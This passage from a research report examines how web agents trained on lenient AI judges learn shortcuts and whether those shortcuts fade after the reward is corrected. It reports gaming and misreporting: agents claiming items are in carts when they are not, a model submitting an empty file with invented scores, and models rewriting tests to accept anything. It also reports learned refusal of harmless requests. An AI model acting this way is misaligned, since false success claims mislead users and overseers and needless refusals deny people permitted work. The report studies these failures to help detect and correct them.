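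The new questions also seem to make better training material. Deng, Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a model on their questions and another on a mix of public sets. Each copy learned to imitate 3,000 runs, which averaged 100 retrieval calls. The copy trained on the new questions scored 63.9% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts, and the other scored 60.7%. The difference is less than two standard errors if the scores are treated as independent samples. Neither copy went through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether such questions would protect an agent from a lenient judge.

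The same idea could work for browser tasks. For example, a task could ask for a price that the hotel's site calculates only after the agent enters the dates, so no snippet can contain it.

### Do agents open fewer pages after training?

No published study appears to have compared how often browser-operating agents open the supporting page before and after training on a lenient judge. The closest figures come from research agents, which call search and page-reading tools instead of clicking through websites.

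*Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) reports how many searches and page visits two agents make on BrowseComp. It gives counts for each agent after reinforcement learning on research questions, and after a method that adds training on long documents assembled from pages in the agents' own runs.

| Agent | Searches | Page visits | Visits per 100 searches |
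|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, research training only | 56.62 | 12.72 | 22 |
| 4 billion parameters, with long documents | 57.22 | 14.39 | 25 |
| 9 billion parameters, research training only | 47.96 | 11.26 | 23 |
| 9 billion parameters, with long documents | 49.57 | 21.34 | 43 |

The larger agent visited almost twice as many pages after practicing on long documents. Some reliance on snippets may therefore come from difficulty with long text, which a stricter judge would not fix. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning itself reduced page visits, because there are no page counts from before that training.

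Other measurements are harder to interpret. The agent in *MTA-Agent* (2026), which answers questions about images, used web search in 72% of its runs before reinforcement learning and in 99% afterward, while its use of a content-extraction tool fell to 24%. But the paper describes the change as a move away from image parsing, so the fall may have little to do with reading web pages. The agent in *WebSeer* (2025) made about three tool calls per question at the start of training and rarely fewer than five afterward, even though its reward did not penalize low tool use. That count includes all tools, so it doesn't show whether the agent opened more pages.

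Some developers don't let the agent choose whether to open a page. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) removed the tool for visiting pages and had the search tool return cleaned passages instead. The search agent in *VerlTool* (2025) trained on snippets alone and earned an extra 0.1 in reward for calling a tool, whatever it did with the result. Training this way uses fewer resources, but it can't teach the agent to recognize when a snippet is not enough, which matters on harder questions. In a comparison of page-reading tools in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025), the version that relied on snippets alone performed worst.

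### Measuring reliance on snippets

A useful measure is the share of answers for which the agent opened a supporting page. For each run that ends in an answer, an evaluator identifies the fact that the answer depends on, then checks whether the agent opened a page stating that fact before it issued `done`. Search results pages and pages that failed to load don't count. Running the same tasks before and after training would give developers the comparison that is now missing. They should report the share separately for runs that the judge passed.

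An agent can open a page and still answer from the snippet, so developers also need paired tasks. They could build a controlled copy of a hotel site and its search results, and write each task in two versions. The page gives a price of 74 euros in both versions, but the snippet gives 74 in one and 58 in the other. An agent that relies on the page should answer 74 both times. The difference in accuracy between the versions shows how much the agent depends on the snippet.

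The answers in the second version also show what the agent did with the page. The next table gives an invented result for 200 such tasks.

| | Answered 74, as on the page | Answered 58, as in the snippet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the page | 92 | 14 | 106 |
| Did not open it | 3 | 91 | 94 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

This agent opened the supporting page in 53% of the tasks and repeated the outdated price in 52.5%, each with a margin of error of about seven points. In 14 runs it opened the page and still gave the snippet's price. In the other 91 runs with the outdated price, it never opened the page. A rule that forces the agent to open pages could lead it to do so in many of those 91 runs without improving its answers.

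Besides price changes, tests could cover other disagreements between the snippet and the page, such as conditions that the snippet cuts off or text about the wrong subject. Deng, Chen and colleagues list mix-ups that they screened out when checking facts, including companies with similar names, a previous holder of the same office and a different season of the same television show. Each could become a paired task in which the snippet looks right until the agent opens the page.

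## Why does an agent take the first plausible item and skip the final check?

An agent that takes the first plausible item never compares it with the others, and one that skips the final check never confirms that its actions worked. Both habits get past a judge because the agent never opened the page that would have revealed the failure.

The evidence for both habits is mostly indirect, because no published study appears to have counted either one in web agents before and after training on a lenient judge. The closest evidence comes from experiments with off-the-shelf models given shopping tasks, error counts for web agents trained in other ways, and tests of agents that work with files instead of browsers.

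### "Cheapest" is a claim about the other items

Some requirements concern only the chosen item. For example, a hotel's own page is enough to show that its rate is refundable. But requirements such as cheapest, best or nearest compare the chosen item with every other item that qualifies, so checking them takes evidence about the items the agent rejected.

Suppose 12 refundable hotels in Lisbon have rooms for the right dates, and the site lists them in an order unrelated to price. An agent that opens only the first hotel has a 1 in 12 chance of finding the cheapest. An agent that compares the first four has a 1 in 3 chance. Either way, the judge receives a page showing a real, refundable hotel.

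The agent can usually collect the missing evidence in one or two steps. A screenshot of the results sorted by price, with the dates and the free-cancellation filter visible, covers all 12 hotels. "Nearest" also depends on the starting point, which the agent looking for a dentist got wrong. "Best" needs a criterion, since a hotel that three guests rated 4.9 is not clearly better than one that two thousand guests rated 4.8. Without one, a judge could accept almost any well-rated hotel.

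Rosset and colleagues call this kind of gap an omission. In their example, the user asks for the highest-ranked hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference, and the agent checks only one of the conference's two divisions. Their Universal Verifier fails the run because the other division is commonly known to exist. However, it accepts a conclusion such as "no online booking available" if no page offers booking and there is no general reason to expect it. A cheaper hotel on the second page of results isn't common knowledge, so a judge can't detect that gap from general knowledge and has to require the sorted page.

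People miss these failures too. The outside annotators first judged each run on their own, then read the Universal Verifier's reasoning. They changed 34 outcome judgments, about one in six, and 31 of those went from success to failure. Some annotators may simply have deferred to the verifier, but one run contained a visible mistake. The task was to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator trusted the result because the agent had set the right filters and sorted by price, but the page showed a cheaper listing.

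### Order effects in model shoppers

Several experiments have measured how strongly order affects models that nobody had trained on a web judge.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which agents search for restaurants or contractors, message them, receive offers and pay. In one test, the search returned three identical businesses in varying order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the third position most often, 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors.

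The order in which offers arrived mattered much more. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. These percentages seem to come from about 15 trials per condition, so they are rough, but every model showed the pattern.

The researchers conclude that the agents settled for the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. Most models also contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. But models that contacted more businesses did not consistently do better, and when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers got 4.3% less value with GPT-4o and 65.4% less with Claude Sonnet 4.

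Other experiments found smaller effects. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had models choose between two products with the same price, rating and specifications, then added a marketing phrase to one and raised its price. The models took the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when other signals were weak. Because each product came first in half of the trials, a model that always took the first option would choose each product 50% of the time, which looks like indifference unless the results are split by position.

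Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked 12 models to recommend one of five hotels whose order, price and other features varied at random. Being listed first raised a hotel's chance by two to four percentage points on average, compared with 31.6 points for a top rating, but one of the models favored the first hotel by about 26 points. The models also acted on list position without mentioning it in their stated reasons, so a judge reading an agent's reasoning would probably not see that order had affected the choice.

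Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products' positions and varied the prices, ratings, review counts and badges, then estimated how much each factor influenced the choice. The table shows how often each model would choose each position if the products were otherwise equally attractive, calculated from these estimates. Without a position effect, each position would get 12.5% of the choices and the top row 50%.

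| Model | Top row | Most favored position | Least favored position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 27% (top row, second column) | 3% (bottom row, first column) |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37% (top row, first column) | 4% (bottom row, second to fourth columns) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 20% (top row, third column) | 6% (bottom row, second column) |

All eight products fit on one screen, so failing to scroll does not explain why the agents favored certain positions. The effect persisted when they were told to ignore position and when they were given the products as a text list without images. The favored position can also change with a model update. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row in its preview version and the top row after its official release.

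Allouah and colleagues also tested whether models notice a better deal when nobody tells them what to look for. One of eight otherwise identical products cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%. Newer models did better, and a 10% discount was much easier to notice. When the user stated a budget, a color or a brand, the newest models almost never chose wrongly. These models seem to follow explicit constraints well but compare products less carefully without them.

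In this shop the agent chose from one screenshot. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that most agents that could move through a shop's pages decided quickly instead of looking for more information, for example by scrolling.

These experiments measure propensity, one of the two factors in exposure. They don't show that training on a lenient judge strengthens the preference. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and they differ too much to predict how a newer model would behave.

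### Clicks that do nothing

The final check matters because actions on websites often fail without a visible error. A click on a filter may do nothing if the page is still loading, and a form may reject an entry but show the warning further up, off the screen. An agent that assumes its action worked will continue with unfiltered results or report a booking that does not exist.

In OpenWebRL, the browser environment helps the agent notice such failures. After each action, it compares the page's structure with the previous version and returns a short text message about what changed. The message might report that a new tab opened, that the text in a box differs from what the agent typed, or that a scroll did not move the page. The agent keeps all of these messages but only the latest screenshot. It can issue several actions in one step, so it also needs the messages to know which ones worked.

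Yang and colleagues compared an agent trained without these messages with one that had them. Both had a limit of 15 steps per run.

| Benchmark | With messages | Without messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 70.1% | 64.9% | −5.2 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | 65.0% | 57.0% | −8.0 points |
| DeepShop | 63.3% | 56.7% | −6.6 points |

The eight-point drop on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web is borderline by itself, because the difference has a standard error of about four points, but the drops on the other two benchmarks make chance an unlikely explanation. The experiment shows that agents do better when they know whether an action worked. Both agents had the same judge, so the experiment doesn't show that training with a lenient judge makes agents stop checking.

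The messages can't replace the final check either. They describe changes in the browser, and a sign-in window that appears after the agent clicks save is also a change. To learn whether the hotel is on the list, the agent has to open the list or find a confirmation on the page.

Xue and colleagues compared six agents on Online-Mind2Web and listed typical incomplete steps, such as filling in a form without clicking "Submit". OpenAI's Operator had the highest success rate, 61.3%, and routinely rechecked the task's requirements and corrected missing or wrong filters. Four of the others succeeded on about 30% of tasks and often overlooked requirements or stopped too soon. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, while most of the others took about as many as a person. We can't tell from this comparison whether rechecking caused the difference, because the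 agents ran on different models. Even with rechecking, errors in filtering and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's failures.

### What a final check earns

A final check changes the outcome only when something has gone wrong, so it rarely affects the reward. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 clicks on save fail silently. An agent that never checks will claim success in all 50 of those runs. An agent that checks might repair 40 and report that it couldn't complete the other 10, for which it gets no reward. The next table applies the in-house error rates of two judges and assumes they hold for this kind of failure.

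| | WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards without checking | 22.5 (50 × 0.45) | 0.5 (50 × 0.01) |
| Rewards with checking, 40 runs repaired | 30.4 (40 × 0.76) | 27.2 (40 × 0.68) |
| Rewards with checking, 25 runs repaired | 19.0 (25 × 0.76) | 17.0 (25 × 0.68) |

With the lenient judge, checking adds about eight rewards per thousand runs if the agent can repair most failures. If it can repair only half, checking lowers its reward, because each time it honestly reports a failure, it gives up the chance that the judge would have passed a false claim of success. The break-even repair rate is 59%, the same ratio (f / p) that determined whether continuing an unfinished task increases reward. With the strict judge, checking always increases reward here, but by at most 27 rewards per thousand runs. Agents will probably be slow to learn the check unless silent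 failures are common in the training tasks.

### Error categories and skipped verification

The Universal Verifier also classifies the agent's mistakes. Rosset and colleagues list insufficient effort (giving up after one failed attempt) and execution errors (such as not using the available filters or skipping required steps) among the failures an agent could have avoided. Claiming that an item is in the cart when the cart is empty counts as a hallucination.

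The reported error counts are averages per run in several broad categories. Selection errors include choosing an item that violates a stated requirement. Execution and strategy errors include skipped steps and stopping too soon, but also miscounting and blocked pages.

| Benchmark | Agent | Selection errors per run | Execution and strategy errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 0.44 | 0.74 |
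| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 0.72 | 1.46 |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 0.49 | 1.05 |

Both types of error are common, but the categories are too broad to show how many came from either habit. Fara-7B learned from demonstrations rather than reinforcement learning, so the counts are also weak evidence about the effect of a judge's rewards. The verifier also has no category for a skipped check that did no harm. If the save worked, an agent that never looked at the list made no error, although it would have made one on a site where the save failed.

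The clearest measurements of shortcuts in multi-step work come from command-line agents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as analyzing service logs or running a data pipeline, and recorded every command they ran and every file they read or wrote. The share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most common category, with 31% of exploits, was sequence manipulation, in which a model reaches the end of a task without doing the required earlier work. This category includes both skipping a mandatory verification step and inventing intermediate results, and Thaman gives no separate figure for skipped verification.

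In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never opened the model file, so it submitted an empty file with invented scores. A web agent would do the equivalent by claiming that a hotel is on the list when the judge only looks at the hotel's page.

Exploits became much more common when tasks reached a fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. The agent could verify its own work in the earlier steps, and Thaman suggests that the inability to verify makes shortcuts more attractive. This explanation may apply less to a web agent, which can usually verify a save by opening the list. Exploit rates also rose for all 13 models on harder versions of the tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12.

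DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with DeepSeek-R1-Zero but had little reinforcement learning, used exploits in only 0.6% of attempts. That suggests a link between reinforcement learning and exploits, although the two models' later training differed in other ways. The result is indirect evidence about web agents, because the tasks involved no browser and the graders were programs, not lenient model judges.

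### When the agent should stop

An agent is sometimes right to skip the last step. If a user asks it to find a flight and prepare the booking, it should stop before paying and ask. A judge that failed every run without a completed purchase would reward agents for spending money without permission.

The Universal Verifier judges a stop at the payment page by whether the user authorized the transaction. An agent without permission to pay succeeds by stopping there, while one with permission fails. Paying without permission is also an error. Such mistakes were rare in the runs Rosset and colleagues examined, at most 0.007 per run on any benchmark, so confusion about payment explains few of the failures there. Training can treat these cases separately, as Fara-1.5 does with a filter for actions that need the user's approval.

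Before stopping to ask for the user's approval, the agent should confirm that the payment page shows the right flight, dates and passengers. This check should not change anything on the site. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent added the part to the cart. The Universal Verifier treated that as an unwanted side effect.

Taking the first suitable item can be right. If a user asks for any refundable hotel under 100 euros, the first one that meets both conditions completes the task, and comparing 12 hotels would waste steps. The habit is harmful when the request calls for a comparison that the agent skips.

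### A purchase that passes

Suppose a user asks the agent to put the cheapest 27-inch monitor with a USB-C port and at least four stars in the cart. The agent searches the shop, opens the first result and finds a suitable monitor for $219 with 4.3 stars. It clicks "Add to cart". A window offers an extended warranty, and the shop won't add the monitor until the buyer accepts or declines. The agent issues `done` and reports that the cheapest suitable monitor is in the cart. But the cart is empty because the agent didn't respond to the warranty offer, and the ninth result was a suitable monitor for $179.

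The judge receives three screenshots (the results, the product page and the warranty window), the action log and the agent's answer.

| Requirement | Why a lenient judge accepts it | Question that would catch the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 27 inches, USB-C, four stars | The product page confirms it | None, since the monitor qualifies |
| Cheapest | The agent's answer makes the claim, and nothing on the screen contradicts it | Which screenshot shows that no suitable monitor costs less? |
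| In the cart | The log contains a click on "Add to cart" | Which screenshot, taken after the click, shows the monitor in the cart? |

Both questions require the judge to point to a specific screenshot, and in this case no such screenshot exists. Asking whether the screenshots are consistent with the agent's answer would not work, because they are consistent with it.

The Universal Verifier also scores each requirement twice, first from the action log alone and then with the screenshots, and treats a disagreement as a possible false claim. From the log alone, the monitor might appear to be in the cart, while the last screenshot shows an unanswered warranty offer. To pass an accurate judge, the agent would have needed to sort by price, choose the $179 monitor, decline the warranty and look at the cart.

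### Measuring both habits

Developers can detect whether an agent takes the first plausible item by varying the position of the right one. For example, they could build a copy of a shop in which 12 monitors meet the stated conditions and exactly one is cheapest, then place that monitor at a random position in the shop's default order. The next table gives invented results for 240 such tasks before and after training on a lenient judge.

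| Position of the cheapest monitor | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 51 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| 4 to 6 | 47 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| 7 to 9 | 46 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| 10 to 12 | 45 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| All | 189 of 240 (79%) | 111 of 240 (46%) |

The agent got slightly better when the cheapest monitor was near the top and much worse when it was further down, so it must have come to rely on the order. A general loss of skill would have lowered the results in all four rows.

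The average rank of the chosen item is a quick summary. Since the cheapest monitor is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, an agent that always finds it will have an average rank of 6.5, while one that always takes the first result will have an average of 1. The rank should refer to the default order, because a careful agent will sort the list and then often pick the top item. On grid pages, developers should also record the row and column, since the favored position differs between models.

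The basic measure of skipped checks is the share of state-changing actions that the agent follows with a check. A state-changing action is meant to alter something on the site, such as applying a filter, submitting a form or adding an item to the cart. The agent has checked an action if it sees the effect on a page before relying on the change or issuing `done`. Seeing the cart counter go from 0 to 1 is enough, so the agent need not open the cart every time.

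An agent can look at the right page and still ignore what is on it, so developers should also plant failures. In the controlled shop, they could make one in ten state-changing clicks do nothing and record what the agent does next. Suppose they plant 200 failures, and the agent repairs 120, reports 20 and claims success in the other 60, so it catches 70% of them. If the judge then passes 27 of the 60 false claims, those 27 runs would teach the agent to skip the check.

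## Do the habits persist after the reward is corrected?

If a developer finds that a judge has been passing agents that never compared any hotels, and replaces it with a strict judge, the agent will still skip the comparison at first. Nobody knows how quickly it would lose the habit, because no published study appears to have replaced a web agent's judge partway through training and then tracked early stopping, snippet answers, first-item choices or skipped checks. The judge comparison in OpenWebRL comes closest, but Yang and colleagues trained a separate agent with each judge, so no agent had to unlearn habits it had learned under another judge.

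The available evidence comes from calculations about the training methods and from experiments on code, chat models and simulators. Some of it suggests that habits linger, and some suggests that they fade quickly.

### Why a strict judge may change little at first

After long training on a lenient judge, the agent might compare hotels in just one run out of fifty. The strict judge would score those runs higher, but only about 15% of groups of eight runs would contain one (1 − 0.98⁸), and fewer than 10% of groups of five would.

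Shortcuts also keep earning some deserved reward because they sometimes work. An accurate judge can lower a shortcut's average reward only to the rate at which the shortcut succeeds.

GRPO can also hinder the correction by discarding groups in which every run gets the same verdict. Verma (2026) calls this advantage collapse in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning on a small budget. If all eight runs at the hotel task stop before saving the hotel, a strict judge rejects all eight and training drops the group. Tasks on which the shortcut always fails may therefore have no effect on training, although the correction should matter most there. The lenient judge would probably have passed some of those runs, so switching to a strict judge can leave the agent with fewer groups to learn from.

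Filtered cloning has a related weakness because it ignores failed runs. Even when the strict judge rejects every wrong answer copied from a snippet, copying becomes rarer only if the agent imitates enough runs without copying. Bai and colleagues expected that training WebGym's agent away from its failures would improve results, but left this out because training was more stable without it.

They also observed that, before training, the agent often repeated an action that had no effect on the page. Filtered cloning made this much rarer but did not end it, probably because some successful runs also contained repeated actions. Bai and colleagues then deleted these steps from the training data, even when the run had succeeded, and the agent learned from substantially fewer runs. The habit came from the original model, not from a lenient judge, but the example shows how useless actions can remain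 in runs that deserve to pass.

A judge's mistakes can also persist after the judge is replaced. If a developer keeps a collection of demonstrations that the old judge selected, like the one Kar and colleagues built, every agent trained on it will imitate the runs that judge wrongly accepted. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a similar filter. Its judge also reports whether the agent went in circles or caused unwanted side effects, but whether a run is kept depends only on whether the judge marked it successful.

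The next judge can have the same problem if a developer trains it on the agent's own runs, as Yang and colleagues did with their own judge. An agent that already takes shortcuts would produce few thorough runs, so the new judge would have few examples from which to learn to tell the two apart. If the old lenient judge also supplied the verdicts, the new one would learn to be lenient.

### The two-strategy example after the correction

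In the earlier example, thorough runs completed 30% of tasks and shortcut runs completed 10%. The strict judge gave them average rewards of 0.211 and 0.077. Suppose training on the lenient judge has reduced thorough runs to 2% of all runs before the developer switches to the strict judge.

Let s be the share of thorough runs. Its log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), are a convenient measure of the agent's preference, because training can move them up or down without limit while s stays between 0 and 1. The average reward is s × 0.211 + (1 − s) × 0.077. Its slope with respect to the log-odds shows how hard training pushes the agent toward thoroughness:

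push = s(1 − s) × (difference in average reward)

After the correction, the push back toward thorough runs is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.134, or 0.0026. When the agent was learning the habit and took shortcuts in 20% of its runs, the lenient judge's push toward the shortcut was 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.183, or 0.029. The push back is about eleven times weaker, mostly because only 2% of runs are now thorough.

GRPO's rescaling narrows the gap a little, because the only passing run in a group gets a large advantage. Averaged over all possible verdicts in groups of eight, the two pushes become 0.0059 and 0.053, a factor of nine apart. But about half the groups now contain only rejected runs, so training drops them. Under the lenient judge, fewer than 1% of groups had identical verdicts at the same 2% share.

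The factor of eleven compares the start of recovery with an early stage of learning the habit. Over the whole path, from 2% thorough runs back to 80%, recovery takes only about 1.4 times as long as the lenient judge took to move the agent the other way, because s(1 − s) has the same values in both directions. Unlike learning the habit, recovery is slowest at the start, and about four fifths of its time passes before thorough runs reach 20%. A developer who tested the agent soon after the switch might see almost no change and wrongly conclude that the new judge was no better.

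The replicator equation, which Rad and colleagues derived for GRPO, predicts a shorter early stage. In that equation, the share itself changes at a speed of s(1 − s) times the reward difference, so its log-odds move at a constant rate. Recovery still takes 1.4 times as long as learning the habit, but a little under half of that time passes before thorough runs reach 20%. The two descriptions make different assumptions about how an update to one behavior affects the others, and nobody has tested which fits a web agent better.

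The result for filtered cloning is similar at first. In 1,000 runs, the agent would produce 20 thorough runs and 980 shortcuts. The strict judge would pass about four of the thorough runs and 75 of the shortcuts, so only about 5% of the passed runs would be thorough. If the agent then produced thorough runs and shortcuts in the same proportions as the runs it was trained on, the thorough share would rise from 2% to 5%, 13%, 30% and 54% over four rounds. The shortcut habit would shrink faster than it grew, because the strict judge passes thorough runs 2.7 times as often as shortcuts, while the lenient judge passed shortcuts only 1.6 times as often as thorough runs. In practice, a round of training may change the agent much less than this calculation assumes, and the four thorough runs that pass in the first round cover at most four tasks.

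All these figures assume that thorough runs still succeed 30% of the time, but an agent that has stopped comparing hotels may get worse at comparing them. If the success rate of thorough runs fell to 15%, the difference in reward would shrink from 0.134 to 0.034, and the push toward thorough runs would be a quarter as strong. At 10%, the strict judge would no longer favor thorough runs.

Another simplification, treating thoroughness as a single choice, makes the example too pessimistic. A thorough run consists of several steps. If a task requires four careful steps and the agent takes each of them 38% of the time, only about 2% of its runs will include all four. But the agent still sorts by price, one of those steps, in 38% of its runs. Any task that sorting alone can solve would reinforce that step, and the agent might then sort more often on harder tasks too.

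### Which habit would fade first?

The same calculation works for the other habits, using the examples from earlier sections. The table assumes the strict judge's in-house error rates and a thorough share of 2% for each habit.

| Habit | Thorough alternative | Difference in average reward | Push toward the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Going on to save the hotel, with a 60% chance of finishing | 0.398 | 0.0078 |
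| Taking the first plausible item | Comparing the items | 0.134 | 0.0026 |
| Answering from snippets | Opening the page, which raises accuracy from 80% to 85.5% | 0.037 | 0.0007 |
| Skipping the final check | Checking, which repairs 40 of 50 silent failures per 1,000 runs | 0.027 | 0.0005 |

The 60% and the other success rates are invented, but the order in which the habits fade probably doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Stopping before a required step never completes the task, so a strict judge clearly separates it from finishing the task. A snippet is usually right and a save usually works, so even an accurate judge gives the agent little reason to change. The habits that do the least harm per run are therefore likely to last longest.

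Early stopping could still be slow to disappear if the agent now does it on every run. The large difference in reward between stopping early and continuing affects training only in groups where at least one run continues. If every run stops early, the strict judge rejects the whole group, so the runs' rewards don't differ.

### Cheating that returned from a few examples

A habit can also persist at a rate too low to notice. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that required combining a set of numbers to reach a target. Each puzzle came with a solution file and a test file, and the model could edit both. It earned the reward if the test passed, so it could succeed by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers used a separate exact check to identify the real solutions.

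The researchers first trained the models to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. All had passed the flawed test, but about 1.2% were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being prompted to cheat. This step closely resembles filtered cloning with a lenient judge. The models then went through reinforcement learning with the same test as the reward.

Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat. With it, two of the models that had not learned to cheat, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated very little at the start of reinforcement learning but reached peak rates of 80% to 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96.3% of its answers. But Llama-3.1-8B still stayed near zero, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time.

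The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without any examples changed the target. If web agents behave similarly, a collection containing runs that stop at the shopping cart could bring back that habit.

Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of cheats in sets of 2,000 examples. Three small models cheated sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were. One ended up cheating about 80% of the time whatever the share, but another leveled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were cheats and at 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% were.

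These results show that a few bad examples can be enough to restart a habit if the reward still has the weakness the habit exploits. A developer who replaces a lenient judge with one that is only somewhat stricter could face this situation. The results don't show that a habit survives an accurate reward, because the flawed test kept rewarding cheating throughout.

The same study also contains evidence that the habit can fade. Khalifa and colleagues took the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and lowered the reward for a detected cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties kept cheating below 20%, with larger penalties reducing it more, and the model kept improving at the real task, even though a cheat still got a higher reward than an honest failure. When they instead removed the cheats from the examples before the imitation stage and left the flawed reward unchanged, cheating stayed near zero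 and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition.

But the penalty did not fully remove cheating outside the puzzles. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues measured how often the model had cheated in solutions that passed the visible tests. The rate was 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B, 38% after training with the flawed reward, and still 15% with the strongest penalty. A web agent that stops taking shortcuts on its training sites might likewise keep taking them elsewhere.

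In the puzzle experiment, any cheat required changing a file, so comparing the files could detect it with certainty. Web developers have no equally reliable test for catching an agent that never compared the hotels, and Khalifa and colleagues note that their environment doesn't cover web agents.

### When honest work rarely pays

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, saw models stop a form of cheating and then return to it. They trained Phi-4-mini (four billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could also rewrite the tests, though nobody told them to.

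Training went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the rewritten versions too, so cheating earned little.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, but rarely succeeded because the problems were hard.
3. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. Successful cheating soon dominated.

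The pattern appeared in both models across five random seeds. To find out why the models returned to cheating, Wu and Tang made the problems easier. Phi-4-mini then never returned to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer of the easier problems, still did. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase in both models. This is good evidence that scarce honest reward caused the return to cheating, because the limit changed the amount of honest reward but left the loophole the same.

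A strict web judge has a milder version of the same effect. It usually rejects more real successes, so it reduces the reward for honest work while removing the reward for shortcuts. On hard tasks with few successes, an agent might explore until it finds a shortcut that the new judge still accepts. However, the loophole in these experiments was open the whole time, and the models returned with a different method from the one they had abandoned. The result therefore supports a warning about hard tasks and imperfect judges more than the claim that an old habit survives a fully corrected reward.

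### Continuing to train the same model

Some experiments change the reward of a model that has already learned bad habits. The most direct is *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which started with chat models that had trained on flawed rewards and learned habits such as padding their answers and refusing harmless requests. The researchers compared each model's responses before and after that training to estimate which features it had learned to pursue. They then removed the features linked to the bad habits and continued training on the rest of the reward.

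The table shows the flawed models and three ways of continuing. The measures come from separate experiments on different habits.

| Measure | After the flawed reward | Continued on the cleaned reward | Cleaned reward plus a penalty for the habit | Imitation of the model's own clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% | 11.5% |
| Answers both longer and worse than alternatives | 42% | 21% | 16% | 24% |
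| Gap between flawed and true reward | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Cleaning the reward cut the habits by half or more but did not eliminate them, and penalizing them worked better than no longer rewarding them. The imitation method, which is close to filtered cloning, samples several answers to each prompt, picks the one that scores best on the penalized reward, discards it if it still shows too much of the habit, and trains the model to imitate the answers that remain. It nearly matched continued reinforcement learning on the cleaned reward, which suggests that cloning can undo a habit if the model still produces enough good answers to copy.

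Some of what remained may come from the training method. While training on the cleaned reward, Beigi and colleagues penalized the model for moving too far from its flawed starting point, which preserves its abilities but could also preserve its habits. The comparison also starts from the flawed model, so we can't tell from it how many harmless requests the model refused before it learned the habit.

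Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, corrected the reward repeatedly during training. Their models wrote counseling replies and short stories, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored them. Every five steps, another language model looked for undesirable patterns in the replies that the reward model favored and could write a new penalty. From then on, a reply lost 0.5 points for each penalized pattern it contained.

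In counseling, this process produced 20 penalties over 200 training steps. Patterns that were rare when their penalty was added disappeared within a few steps. The most common ones became much rarer but persisted at low rates until the end of training. The share of replies opening with "Okay" kept growing until a penalty targeted that pattern. At the end, the average reply showed fewer than two of the 20 patterns, compared with more than four after training with the reward model alone. Without penalties, the average almost tripled during training, so it probably began at about one and a half, and the penalties seem to have kept it near that level.

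Common habits lingered, which fits the prediction that weak training pressure takes a long time to remove a behavior completely. But the reward model still scored the old patterns higher throughout, and the penalties only offset this advantage. An accurate reward might have removed the habits.

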